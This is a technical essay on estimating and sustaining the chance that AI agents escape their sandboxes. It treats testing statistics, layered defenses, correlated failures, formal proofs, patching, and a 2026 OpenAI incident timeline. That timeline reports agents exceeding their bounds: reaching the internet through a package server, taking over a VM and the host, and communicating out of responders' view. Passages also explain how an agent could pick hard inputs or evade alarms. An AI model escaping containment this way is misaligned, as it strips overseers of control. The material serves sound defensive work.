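Anderson's paper actually gives 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance that the defender has found the right one. Those figures would require 100 million hours of testing, not the ten million the paper states. The corrected figures make the argument stronger. *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Anderson's 2002 follow-up, repeats the example with a million hours for the defender, which gives a chance of about 0.1%.

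Finding one bug is easier than finding all of them, as *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* summarizes the argument. To hold the attacker's chance of success in a year to 1%, the defender would first have to remove 99% of the bugs. That would take 4.6 billion hours of testing, or 4.6 million for each hour the attacker spends.

In Böhme and Falk's illustration, an attacker with 100 times as many machines finds at most five new critical bugs, which seems to conflict with Anderson's example. The results differ because Böhme and Falk assume that some bugs are much rarer than others, so the defender removes the ones an attacker would find first. Anderson's bugs are all equally rare, so removing 10,000 barely affects what the attacker finds. Syzbot's crash counts show that real bugs vary greatly in rarity, but years of fuzzing remove the common ones. A well-tested hypervisor may therefore resemble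 Anderson's product more than a new one does.

Anderson considers three ways out of this problem. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security, in which case the attacker needs 100 helpers. In the invented example, the agent's 20 copies work 43 times as many hours in 90 days as the attacker does in a year, which would give them a 35% chance of finding at least one such bug. Second, a single change could remove a whole class of bugs, such as a new compiler that prevents a common memory error. Third, developers can make the critical part small enough to find all the bugs in it. The last two seem more promising against an agent because they reduce the number of flaws instead of relying on the attacker's lack of time.

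### Comparing the answers

The three formulas give similar answers for a million attempts with at most a 1% chance of escape.

| Method | Tests per attempt | What equal numbers of tests and attempts would show | What it assumes besides representative tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | 300 | A 95% chance of escape remains possible | Every test is clean, and 95% confidence is enough |
| Bayesian formula | 99 | A 50% chance of escape | Every test is clean, and every p was equally likely beforehand |
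| Bishop–Bloomfield bound | 370 | Up to 3.7 escapes on average | The layer began with ten flaws, and every fix worked |

The three figures agree partly by luck, since the last one depends on a guess that there are ten flaws. Still, all three show that running one test for each of the agent's attempts is far too little. An operator who wants a 0.1% chance of escape instead of 1% needs ten times as many tests under any of the three calculations.

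A few hundred tests per attempt is a reasonable minimum for a layer that passes them all, if the tests are representative of the attempts. For a layer with many flaws, where testers keep finding and fixing them, the Bishop–Bloomfield bound requires many more.

### When attempts are better aimed than tests

Bishop and Povyakalo worked out how much evidence tests provide when real use has a different mix of inputs. In the worst case, n tests provide only as much evidence as n/S tests with the same mix as real use. For each class of inputs, its share of real use is divided by its share of the tests, and S is the largest result.

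In one example, testers run 3,000 tests across five classes, with only six (0.2%) in the rarest class. If that class turns out to make up 10.2% of real use, its share is 51 times what it was in testing, so S is 51 and the 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 59. The upper limit on the chance of failure then rises from 0.1% to about 5%, or 4% by an exact calculation.

Suppose testers send 300 million inputs to a sandbox's virtual disk, and one in 1,000 contains an unusual sequence of commands. An agent that has read the source code uses that sequence in half its attempts. S is then 500, and the 300 million inputs are equivalent to only 600,000 tests. The rule of three would limit p to one in 200,000, which allows an average of five escapes in a million attempts.

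Testers who know about such a mismatch can correct it with relatively few extra tests. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, 300 extra tests in the rare class reduce the increase from 51-fold to just over twofold. In the sandbox, about 150 million more tests of the unusual sequence, half as many as in the first campaign, would restore the original claim. If the testers never tried the sequence, S has no limit and the 300 million tests support no claim about it.

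Sorting inputs by the code they run doesn't solve the problem either. Bishop shows how to adjust the failure bound when real use runs some parts of a program more often than the tests did. In one small example, a branch that ran in 1% of the tests runs in half of real use, and the bound rises 17-fold. But Bishop concedes that the failure rate can change even when each part of the code runs as often as before, if more of the values passing through it are dangerous. The FFmpeg flaw that fuzzers had missed was of this kind.

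According to Anderson's follow-up, if finding bugs becomes ten times easier for everyone, testers and attackers gain equally, and the chance of a failure after a given amount of testing stays the same. That chance changes when only one side has the better tool. If an agent finds every kind of flaw 1,000 times as efficiently as the fuzzer that tested the layer, one of its attempts is equivalent to 1,000 of the fuzzer's. The operator would then need 300,000 fuzzer tests for each of the agent's attempts.

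### Testing with an agent at least as capable

The natural response is to test with an agent at least as capable as the one defenders want to contain. In Anderson's model, this restores the balance between the two sides because they then search equally well.

It also suggests counting a whole campaign as a single attempt when the agent learns from its failures, because the attempts within that campaign aren't independent. The testers give a group of agents the full budget, the same tools and the same means of sharing notes, and see whether any of them escapes. Then they reset everything and repeat.

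By the rule of three, 300 such campaigns without an escape would limit the chance of an escape in the next one to 1%, with 95% confidence. The Bayesian formula requires 98 campaigns. Counting campaigns instead of runs fixes the independence problem but doesn't reduce the amount of testing. In the invented example, 300 campaigns of 21,600 runs again come to about 6.5 million runs.

Most operators could afford only a few campaigns. Twenty would cost about $430,000 at $1 a run, and even if none ended in an escape, the chance of escape could still be as high as 14%. They would still be worth running, because a capable agent finds flaws that developers can then fix. Twenty campaigns would almost certainly reveal a flaw that agents would find in half of all campaigns.

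Testers can get more from each run by telling the agent to escape, as SandboxEscapeBench does. An agent doing ordinary tasks may rarely try. If only one in 1,000 of its runs included a serious attempt, the 21,600 runs would contain about 22 such attempts, and about 6,500 test runs would be enough. But the claim would then also depend on the share of runs in which the agent tries, and OpenAI's agents became more inclined to probe their surroundings during training.

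Two equally capable agents may look for flaws in different places. Anderson points out that software can seem very reliable after one person has tested it for a long time, and then another person quickly finds several bugs. The best test agent is therefore the same model that the operator plans to contain, with other strong models added to find what it misses. If the contained model later gains abilities that the test agents lacked, the earlier tests will understate the risk.

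### Forecasting rare behavior from small samples

If a claim depends on how often an agent tries to escape, the operator needs to estimate a rate that may be too low to show up in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for behavior this rare. It relies on the fact that a model's responses to the same query vary. A query that gets a harmless answer once may still have a one in a million chance of getting a harmful one, and researchers can measure that chance.

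The more queries people send, the worse the worst one is likely to be. Write Q(n) for the highest chance of harmful behavior to expect among n queries. Jones and colleagues found that it roughly follows

−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−β)

where C and β are constants that they fit to the ten worst queries in a small sample. In an invented series, the worst of 100 queries has a one in a million chance of producing the behavior, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The exponent has dropped from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Applying the same factor twice more predicts a chance of about one in 60 for the worst of 100,000 queries.

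The researchers tested the method on requests for harmful instructions about 19 chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of sample size and model they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

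They also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere, with an average error of about five percentage points. However, the questions were multiple choice, and an agent's answer may not match what it does with a command line.

A tenfold error is tolerable when deciding which risks to study first, but in an assurance claim it can mean that a reported 1% chance of escape is really 10%. Jones and colleagues also assume that queries after release are of the same kind as those in the test and that attackers don't adapt. They leave cases where either assumption fails to later work.

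The same forecasts can help a defender choose a test agent. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether an expensive model or many more tries by a cheap one would find worse queries on a fixed budget. The forecasts correctly predicted the better option 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the options differed by more than a hundredfold.

Newer methods try to measure rare behavior with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes steering a model toward harmful answers and then correcting the estimate for the steering. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works in stages. To estimate a probability of one in 1,000, such a method can find the worst tenth of responses, then the worst tenth of responses at least that bad, and then repeat that step once.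 Each stage needs only enough samples to measure a one in ten chance.

Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. Their estimates varied a lot with how they generated the prompts, and they warn against reading the estimates as rates for real use. They also point out that red teaming, in which testers search for inputs that make a model misbehave, finds failures without showing how likely they are.

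These methods can estimate how often an agent tries to escape, but they are much less useful for estimating whether the isolation layer will hold. Jones and colleagues' method needs queries with small but measurable chances of causing harm, and Eshra and colleagues' method needs a score for how bad each response is. But a hypervisor that handles an input correctly once will usually do so every time, and a refused command rarely shows how close the agent came to a flaw.

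## Adding layers and proofs where testing cannot reach

An operator who can't run 300 clean tests for every attempt can put a second layer behind the first, or prove that part of the boundary has no flaw.

Suppose two layers each have a p of one in 10,000. These figures can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently and the agent has to defeat both in the same attempt. The product, one in 100 million, is just low enough to support a claim of at most a 1% chance of escape in a million attempts.

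### When the agent keeps its gains

An agent that breaks out of a container inside a virtual machine can spend the rest of its attempts on the virtual machine, without having to escape the container again each time. Each layer takes 10,000 attempts on average, so the agent needs 20,000 to get through both, instead of the 100 million it would need if it had to break through both in the same attempt.

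After n attempts, the agent is still inside if none has succeeded, which has a chance of about e^(−np), or if exactly one has, which has a chance of about np × e^(−np). So

P(escape) ≈ 1 − (1 + np) × e^(−np)

| Attempts | One layer | Two layers, both defeated in the same attempt | Two layers, agent keeps its gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.001% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.01% | 26% |
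| 100,000 | 99.995% | 0.1% | 99.95% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 1% | Almost 100% |

If the agent keeps its progress between attempts, the second layer still cuts the risk to about a twentieth over 1,000 attempts, but it makes almost no difference over 100,000.

Frequently rebuilding the whole sandbox takes those gains away. If the operator rebuilds it after every 100 attempts, the chance of an escape over a million attempts falls to 39%. Rebuilding after every ten lowers it to about 4%. But the rebuilt sandbox has the same flaws, so this works only if the agent can't carry over a record of how it defeated the first layer. With such a record, it could be back at the second layer after one attempt.

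An alarm on the inner layer can help more. Suppose it detects 99 out of 100 breaks in that layer, and the operator permanently stops the agent at the first one detected. The agent can then escape only if the alarm misses its first break, so the chance of an escape is at most 1%, however many attempts it makes. This assumes that the alarm misses breaks at random. An agent that finds a way through the inner layer that the alarm doesn't detect could use it every time.

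### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Engineers often duplicate hardware because physical parts wear out independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that duplicating software doesn't necessarily bring the same benefit, because software fails from design mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system accepts the majority's answer. Some engineers hoped that the teams would make different mistakes.

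The best-known test of that hope is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

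The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But on 1,255 tests, two or more versions failed. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. The excess was about 100 standard deviations. On two of the tests, eight versions failed.

Some pairs were much worse than average. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed 323 times in a million tests, and version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed on every one of those 323 tests, so it would have been no use as a backup for version 8. If the two had failed independently, they would probably not have failed together even once.

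About half of the faults involved more than one version. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different answer in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that ordinary testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the shared ones. If testing does this, two well-tested layers could have a larger share of their remaining flaws in common than two untested ones.

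Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one application and don't claim that multiple versions are useless. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some of these critics of misdescribing it. The result is still strong enough that an operator shouldn't assume layers fail independently without evidence about those particular layers.

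The question has become practical again because AI has made extra versions easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started using language models to write many versions of a program from one specification. An operator could get several filters or gateways this way, but versions from the same model may well share the same mistakes, and an agent based on that model might be good at finding them.

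### Inputs that are hard for every layer

Eckhardt and Lee explained mathematically why independently written programs can still fail on the same inputs. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, summarize the idea as variation in difficulty. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, so if one program fails on an input, that input is probably hard and the other program is more likely to fail too.

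Write θ_A for the chance that a layer developed like layer A fails on a particular input, and θ_B for the same chance for layer B. Both vary from input to input. Averaged over all inputs,

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where p_A and p_B are the average failure rates. The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both layers. It is zero if difficulty for one is unrelated to difficulty for the other, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Very different designs may therefore do better than independence predicts.

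Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, each layer has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input, and neither fails on the rest. Each layer then fails on one input in 10,000, as before. But both fail on one input in 100,000 (1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10), which is 1,000 times the rate given by the simple product. A million random attempts would produce ten joint failures on average.

An agent that learns to recognize the hard inputs would do far better than that. If it sends only those, each attempt has a 1% chance of defeating both layers.

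Testers can't easily check whether layers fail independently at these rates. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to replace an experiment. Showing that two layers fail together less than once in 100 million attempts takes 300 million tests of the pair without a joint failure, which is the testing the second layer was supposed to make unnecessary.

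### Kernels, keys and people in common

A shared part can make two layers fail together even if their own code has nothing in common.

| What the layers share | How one failure can defeat both | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | A container's restricted view and its system-call filter both rely on the host's kernel | Give one layer its own kernel |
| Processor | A fault in the chip affects every layer that runs on it | Put the outer layer on another machine |
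| Credential | One stolen key opens both | Use a different key for each layer |
| Administrator | One person makes the same wrong setting twice | Have somebody else configure or review one layer |

Suppose two layers would together fail on one attempt in 100 million if their failures were independent, but one attempt in 100,000 triggers a flaw in a kernel they share. The pair's p is then about one in 100,000, only ten times lower than a single layer's. Adding a third and a fourth layer on the same kernel would hardly change it.

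Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers don't rely on redundancy alone. They also look for ways all the copies could fail together, and change the design to prevent that. One aircraft crashed because a single kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

Littlewood and Rushby describe a subtler case. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty. The aircraft had two computers for moving fuel between tanks. Both had faults, and the system selected one as the healthier even though it couldn't send commands to the pumps. A separate device tracked the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both computers had failed. A monitor outside a sandbox would have a similar weakness if an "all is well" message from inside could switch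 it off.

### Pairing a tested layer with one that may be perfect

For two ordinary layers, an operator needs to know how often each fails and how their weak spots overlap. Littlewood and Rushby found a kind of pair for which two probabilities are enough. Layer A is complicated, and testing shows that it fails with a small probability p_A. Layer B is so simple that it may have no flaws at all. Here p_B is the probability that it has at least one flaw.

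They had in mind the Sizewell B reactor. Its main shutdown computer, the one that passed 5,000 simulated emergencies, runs about 100,000 lines of code. A much simpler hard-wired system, which doesn't depend on software, can also shut the reactor down.

The pair fails only if A fails and B has a flaw. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that a flawed B fails every time A does. Whether B has a flaw is a fixed fact about B and doesn't depend on the input. If the operator knows p_A and p_B, A's failure on a particular input reveals nothing more about B, so the two figures can be multiplied:

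chance of failure on one attempt ≤ p_A × p_B

One figure comes from testing and the other expresses confidence in the design and its proof. The operator's doubts about the two layers may be linked, so Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for anything that could defeat both, such as a shared part or a misunderstanding about what the system has to prevent. With p_A at one in 1,000, p_B at one in 100 and C at one in 100,000, the total is about two in 100,000. Guidelines for British nuclear plants recommend never claiming a C below one in 100,000, so lowering p_A and p_B can at most halve this total.

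Littlewood and Rushby calculate the risk of a single attempt. Over many attempts, the pair does much better than the usual formula suggests, because B either has a flaw or doesn't, and more attempts can't give it one. Leaving C aside,

P(escape in n attempts) ≤ p_B × [1 − (1 − p_A)^n]

In this example, a container with p_A of one in 10,000 sits behind a gateway, B, that the operator is 99% sure has no flaw. The last column shows the result of multiplying p_A by the 1% chance that B has a flaw, which gives one in a million, and wrongly treating every attempt as a new chance for B to have a flaw.

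| Attempts | Container alone | Container and gateway, at most | Ordinary formula with p of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.6% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 1% | 63% |

The risk never rises above p_B, even if the agent keeps its gains after defeating the container, because a flawless gateway will withstand any number of attempts. But better testing of the container barely helps at a million attempts, so someone who wants to claim a 0.1% chance of escape has to be 99.9% sure that the gateway is flawless.

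The operator still has to add C, and one in 100,000 is probably too low a value for a sandbox. An agent with a large budget can search for shared flaws that few inputs trigger, so C has to be the chance that any such flaw exists within the agent's reach. If the operator sets C at 2%, the limit on the risk rises from 1% to 3%.

The result also depends on these conditions:

- The gateway must be able to stop every relevant escape without help from the container. A network gateway can't protect against an agent that crashes the host.
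- "Perfect" means that the gateway never allows an escape, which is a stronger requirement than meeting its written specification.
- The tests of the container must resemble the agent's attempts.
- If anyone finds a flaw in the gateway, the claim is void. Littlewood and Rushby would replace the whole layer.

They consider a p_B between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for thoroughly verified software, but concede that nobody has experience in assigning such figures. If the operator has only confidence limits on p_A and p_B, they suggest using a rule from later work, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". For example, if the operator is 95% sure that p_A is below one in 10,000 and 90% sure that p_B is below one in 10,000, the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so the operator can be 85% sure that the product is below one in 100 million.

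Few existing layers are simple enough to be B. Even a microVM monitor has tens of thousands of lines of code. A better candidate is a small gateway on its own machine that forwards messages in one fixed format to one address and drops everything else.

### What seL4's proofs cover

The best evidence that a layer has no flaw is a machine-checked proof. Someone writes down exactly what the software must do, in a formal language. A step-by-step proof then shows that the code does this, and a small program called a proof checker verifies every step. Within its assumptions, the proof covers every possible input, so it doesn't weaken as attempts increase, and an agent gains nothing by choosing its inputs cleverly.

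seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel reduced to a few basic functions, and its developers designed it to keep programs apart. The seL4 project has proved that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires and nothing else. In some configurations, the proofs also cover the machine code that the processor runs. They show that a program can't change data without permission, interfere with another program's access to resources, or learn another program's information without authorization.

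The project reports no functional defect in the verified code since it finished the main proof in 2009. But developers have found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the code that starts the system. They have also found defects in unverified configurations, such as those for multiple processor cores and for Intel's virtualization features. An operator who wants to run virtual machines on an ordinary server might need those configurations.

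Fuzzing results support the idea that proofs work. Researchers fuzzed CompCert, a compiler with a similar proof, for six CPU-years and found no case in which its development version produced wrong code. They found such cases in every other compiler they tested.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The proofs assume that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of assembly code are correct, and that about 1,200 lines of startup code leave the kernel in the right state. They also assume that the kernel manages the processor's caches properly and that no device with direct access to memory misbehaves. This list is much shorter than the kernel's code, so reviewers can concentrate on it.

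The proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines to cover 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Hardly anyone could put that much work into proving an isolation layer.

### Proofs that AI wrote for 123 libraries

AI has changed how much work it takes to write proofs. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that proofs suit language models unusually well, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. Nobody has to trust the model to get the proof right.

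Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented proofs that Claude wrote in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs cover compiled code from 123 open-source libraries in OSS-Fuzz. The researchers turned existing fuzz tests into statements about all inputs up to a set size, and Claude had to prove that the programs survive every such input.

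According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proof work took a few weeks. For each entry point, the proof shows that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

The proofs are too long for a person to review, but a proof checker can check them. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total in its title. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language report, puts a typical proof at about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. OpenNET also reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. A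 proof that depends on a fix protects only operators who install the fixed version.

An operator can make some of the assumptions true. For example, a gateway that rejects every file of 64 MB or more keeps input files within the proofs' size limit. Other assumptions are harder to meet. The proofs model each program as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, running on a RISC-V processor under a simplified model of Linux. Most servers use x86 processors, and a hypervisor normally runs several threads and controls real hardware.

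Other researchers are closing part of that gap. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two security companies believe is the first published end-to-end proof for a complete x86 program of a common type, as Linux runs it. x86 instructions are notably harder to model than RISC-V ones. Because the proof covers the compiled program, nobody has to trust the compiler.

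Proofs that a program never crashes also do not rule out logic errors, such as accepting a forged certificate. OpenNET describes one stronger proof, produced by Claude, that the Linux kernel's version of zlib compression follows the published zlib standard. Such proofs require someone to specify the correct behavior, and few parts of a sandbox have a standard that does this.

### Where a proved layer can still fail

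A checker ensures that a proof is valid, but somebody still has to decide whether it proves the right thing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports the same difficulty in practice. Its researchers spent most of their time revising Claude's definitions until a person could read and check them.

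Mistakes at this stage can survive an expert review. In October 2025, Succinct announced a formal verification of the core parts of a virtual machine that produces cryptographic evidence that it ran a program correctly. In a later article, Gunton described the verification's known limitations and gaps that people had discovered only afterward. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about proofs in general but says that the words "formally verified" give little confidence because people use them for very different things.

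A sandbox's specification has to cover everything that counts as an escape. A proof that no program can write outside a shared folder doesn't rule out reading outside it. A proof that covers both still doesn't rule out a program crashing the host.

seL4's proven guarantee that programs can't change each other's data holds only if the operator hasn't configured the system to let them. The project has tools that provably set up the system to match a written description, but the description can still be wrong. If the description gives the agent a token for the whole code server, the kernel will let the agent use that token.

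Side channels leak information indirectly, for example through how long an operation takes. seL4's proofs cover the places where the kernel stores information, but not timing. An agent could therefore use timing to learn a secret from another program on the same machine without violating anything the project has proved.

Hardware faults are the clearest case in which risk still grows with attempts. Suppose one input in a trillion coincides with a memory fault that opens the boundary. The 156 billion inputs in the invented example would then carry a 14% chance of an escape, even with a perfect proof of the software. An operator should therefore estimate the chance that each important assumption fails, and ask whether that chance applies once, as with a wrong specification, or to every attempt, as with a hardware fault.

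### A thousand times as many attempts

Suppose the agent's budget rises from a million attempts to a billion and the operator still wants at most a 1% chance of escape. The next table uses the earlier speeds and prices to compare the costs of testing, extra layers and proof.

| Method | For a million attempts | For a billion attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by input | 300 million clean tests, or 3.5 days on one machine | 300 billion, or 9.5 years on one machine |
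| Testing by run | About $300 million | About $300 billion |
| Independent layers, all defeated in the same attempt | Two with p of one in 10,000 | The same two and one with p of one in 1,000 |
| Independent layers, agent keeps its gains | About 125 with p of one in 10,000 | More than 100,000 |
| Proof | One proof that the operator is at least 99% sure of | The same proof |

Adding layers looks most efficient if the agent has to defeat them all at once, but this is rarely true of a nested sandbox. If the agent can stay past each layer it defeats, the number of layers has to rise almost in proportion to the number of attempts, which is unworkable. A second layer is still worth having if the agent gets few attempts, or because it gives an alarm more time to work.

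Testing by input is practical in both columns. Testing for the larger budget takes nine and a half years on one machine, or three and a half days on 1,000 machines, much less than the 20 person-years that seL4's proof took. But if each of the agent's inputs is 1,000 times as likely to hit a flaw as the fuzzer's, that testing takes about 9,500 machine-years. A proof avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its inputs.

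Proofs are also getting faster to produce. Theorem's *lf-lean* reports a 350-fold speedup over manual work in a project that translated formally verified material from one proof language to another. At that rate, 20 person-years of work would take about three weeks, though proving a new kernel correct is a different and probably harder task.

For a budget of billions of inputs, the most promising plan is to make one outer layer small enough to prove and to keep the larger, tested layer inside it. The operator can then spend most of the testing money on whatever the proof assumes. The seL4 project already does some of this by running hundreds of tests on every code change, many of which check code that the proofs assume is correct, such as cache handling.

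## Keeping the assurance claim current

The tests or proofs behind an assurance claim apply to one version of the containment layer, one configuration, one agent and one attempt budget. The claim expires when any of these changes, and in a working system most of them change within weeks. Age alone doesn't invalidate the claim, because an unchanged hypervisor facing the same agent has the same per-attempt escape probability after a year as on its first day.

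### Five changes that end a claim

| What changes | What should trigger a retest | How an operator can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A new version of anything the agent can reach, including a security fix | The running version differs from the one in the test record |
| Configuration | A new permission, network route, credential or default setting | An automatic daily comparison of the running system with the tested one |
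| Published flaws | A notice about any component the agent can reach | Suppliers' security notices, checked daily against the list of components |
| Agent | A new model, further training, a new tool or a longer time limit | More probing in the logs, or a better score on an escape benchmark |
| Attempt budget | More copies, faster inputs or a longer period than the claim allows | A running count of attempts, kept outside the sandbox |

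Configuration changes are easy to miss because each one may look harmless. In the technical report on its 2026 incident, OpenAI attributes accidental security gaps to human error, seemingly unrelated changes that combine over days or weeks, and people not realizing the system they are changing matters for security. Reviewing changes one at a time won't catch a dangerous combination, so the operator should compare the whole running configuration with the one testers examined.

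A new model release is easy to notice, but an agent can also change during a task. Ramesh (2026) reports in *When the sandbox won't hold* that Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, thinks a long task can create new risks as it proceeds. Alabi wants somebody to recheck the model's abilities and tools after each change and decide whether to let it continue. Nobody can repeat a large test mid-run, but an operator can stop any run that gains access it didn't have at the start.

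The simplest case is an agent that gets more attempts. If the operator in the invented example goes from 20 copies to 40, a 1% chance of escape becomes roughly 2% on the same evidence. The operator can accept the higher figure or collect twice as many clean tests.

### How long flaws last, and who else finds them

An operator might hope that other people will find and fix a layer's remaining flaws before the agent finds them. The best-known data on this come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), in which Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied flaws that their finders had kept secret. According to Federal Times, the study covered more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016, of which 40% were still unknown to the public.

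The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average. In the findings that Durusau reproduces, a quarter survived less than 1.51 years and a quarter more than 9.5. After a year, somebody else had found and published about 5.7% of a given stockpile. A constant rate of 5.7% a year would have removed only about 8% of the flaws in the first 1.51 years, rather than a quarter, so an operator shouldn't use the 6.9-year average or the 5.7% figure as a fixed rate.

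Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the sample is small and may not be typical. The sample also shows how often a flaw became public, not how often a second party found it in secret. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, an exploit seller said the average life was closer to one year. The disagreement hardly matters for a 90-day claim, because even with an average life of one year, about 78% of flaws would outlast the claim if they disappeared at a constant rate.

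Copies of one model probably find the same flaws far more often than RAND's human researchers did. On July 9, 2026, one of OpenAI's agents gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. Later that night a second agent did the same, independently according to OpenAI. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they are another reason to test the layer with the same model it has to contain.

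### From publication to use

Once a flaw is public, attackers who use it tend to do so quickly. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates that in 2025 exploitation began a mean of seven days before the patch was released. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* puts the mean at 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024.

The measure covers only exploited flaws, and most published flaws are never exploited. *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026), from the security vendor Rapid7, counts 146 newly published serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. Those 146 were about 0.8% of the flaws disclosed. The median time between a flaw's publication and its entry in the US government's catalog of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5.0.

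An operator who checks for new flaws once a month will learn of many exploited flaws too late. Daily checks help, but they can't catch a flaw that attackers use before anyone publishes it. The original tests therefore still have to limit the risk from unknown flaws.

These figures mostly describe human attackers. Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. But an agent inside a sandbox can also look up new flaws. On July 19, 2026, agents at OpenAI noticed that the machine they were running on had a recently published kernel flaw, and used it to get from a container to the host.

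Fast patching conflicts with long testing, because every patch is new code that has to be tested again. Suppose the operator in the invented example wants to keep the chance of an escape below 10% over 21,600 runs. That takes about 650,000 clean test runs by the rule of three. At two hours per run, the operator would need about 7,700 copies of the agent running in parallel to finish in a week. An operator who patches weekly and has fewer copies would never finish testing one version before the next patch.

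Leaving a known flaw open would be worse than patching it and invalidating the old tests. The operator can install the patch at once and reduce the attempt budget until the patched version has been tested enough to support the full budget. After 65,000 clean runs on the patched version, for example, the same 10% limit allows the agent about 2,160 runs, or nine days of work.

### OpenAI's sandbox from May to July 2026

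OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package server. Suppose the company had held an assurance claim that agents couldn't get out of this environment. The table shows when that claim should have lapsed. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report, except for June 11, which comes from a company talk, as reported in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

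| Date | What happened | Consequence for a claim |
|---|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet through the server. It failed but left a file there | An agent had changed something outside its boundary |
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet through the server | The claim was plainly false |
| June 11 | Training of a more persistent model began | The tests no longer covered the agent |
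| June 27 | An alert led staff to an evaluation that was misusing the server. They let it continue | Nobody acted on an expiry condition |
| July 4 | The agents' activity knocked out the server, which led to fixes | The tests no longer covered the code or its configuration |
| July 7 | The evaluations resumed | The fixed system needed its own evidence |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet through a different flaw in the same server | The claim was false again |
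| July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents with a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets | Twelve days had passed since the second escape began |

OpenAI's account starts on May 8, but the first sign probably came earlier, because its list of key events includes a file that agents wrote to the server on April 20. A period with no detected escapes is therefore weak evidence for the assurance claim unless the operator would have noticed an escape.

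In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. But OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. A list of expiry conditions needs a named person who will be told when any of them occurs and who can stop the work.

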